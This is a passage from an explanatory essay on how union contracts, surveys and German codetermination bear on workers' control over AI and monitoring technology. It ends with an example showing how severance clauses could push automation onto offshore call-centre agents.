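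Winning a contract clause against layoffs caused by technology doesn't guarantee that it will save jobs. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion* reports that the telephone company Telus has cut 11,000 Canadian jobs since 2023, and its rival Bell about 8,000, despite such clauses. Some of these cuts probably had other causes. This possibility also makes the clauses weaker, because a union may have to prove that technology caused the layoffs.

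### Comparing workers with and without a say

These cases can't show what would have happened without bargaining. Surveys cover more workplaces but measure something less definite. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) asked 1,634 American union members in early 2025 about software that monitors workers or assigns their tasks. Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one term covering such software, most often a right to notice, and 42 per cent didn't know. About a quarter of all members said they understood how these tools affected their job but had no meaningful input into the technology.

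Members who reported more contract terms also reported more input. In the survey's appendix, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth estimates that each extra term goes with 0.21 points more input on a five-point scale, after allowing for workers' backgrounds, industries and unions. But people who follow their union closely may be more likely both to know their contract and to feel they have influence. Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the terms caused the difference, and some of his results suggest that members don't know their contracts well. Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier were more likely to report such terms (51 per cent) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36 per cent), the opposite of what he expected.

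The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries in 2022 and found a similar pattern. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more positive about AI's effect on their performance and working conditions. Again, consultation may not be the reason, since an employer that consults its staff may also treat them well in other ways. The survey covered only people in work, so it missed anyone whom AI had left unemployed.

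Germany offers a better test of shared control, although it does not concern AI. *Labor in the Boardroom*, a 2021 study by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a change in German law in August 1994. Until then, stock corporations had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on the board that supervises management. The reform removed this requirement for smaller corporations founded afterwards but kept it for existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the change should otherwise be much alike, so differences between them probably result from the workers' seats.

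Companies with worker directors had more equipment and buildings than similar companies. They also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers, but they didn't pay more. This is fairly strong evidence against the fear that owners will invest less if they have to share control with workers. The pay result is less encouraging for workers who hope that a few board seats will raise their wages. Owners still held two thirds of the seats and could outvote the worker directors, and some of the extra investment may have gone into machines that replaced less skilled staff.

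German workers can also elect works councils, which represent everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. If the employer plans large job cuts, the council can make it negotiate compensation but can't stop the cuts. Call centre agents in Germany would therefore have more control over software that records their calls than over a chatbot that replaces them.

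### People outside the negotiation

Most American workers have neither a works council nor a union. Unions represented 11.2 per cent of American workers in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The share was about 36 per cent in education and libraries but only 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance, where much of the work is the kind AI can do. Kochan and colleagues think employers without unions could copy Kaiser's teams, but they question whether workers' input would have much influence without collective power.

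Unions also tend to bargain with the company that buys an AI system, not the one that builds it. Aramayo told the Senate that outside vendors design hotel software to appeal to employers, and consider the housekeeper's experience only as far as it helps sales. A union can still influence the settings, as the housekeepers did, but it has more trouble getting a vendor to develop a different product, such as the self-propelled cart Aramayo wants. UNITE HERE has worked directly with one developer, Goodwrx, whose app offers hospitality workers extra shifts at union pay. Kochan and colleagues hope that a customer as large as Kaiser could persuade vendors to start from problems its staff identify, but the agreement doesn't require Kaiser to try.

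Customers and job applicants also have no part in the bargaining. Kaiser's task force has no places for patients, although both sides say they want to serve them, and severance terms do nothing for people the employer never hires. Sometimes workers' interests match the public's. Aramayo argued that a bartender can refuse to serve someone who is drunk, while a self-checkout machine at a baseball stadium may not detect it. But a union that wanted to keep an unnecessary job could make the same kind of argument, and customers would pay for it.

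A good contract could make things worse for the agents in Manila. Suppose the company in Chicago also employs unionised agents, and their contract requires it to pay each of them $20,000 if a chatbot replaces them. It owes nothing to the agents in Manila, who work for a contractor. If the chatbot can replace only half of the agents, the company has a reason to start in Manila, because it avoids a $20,000 payment each time it replaces an agent there instead of one of its own.
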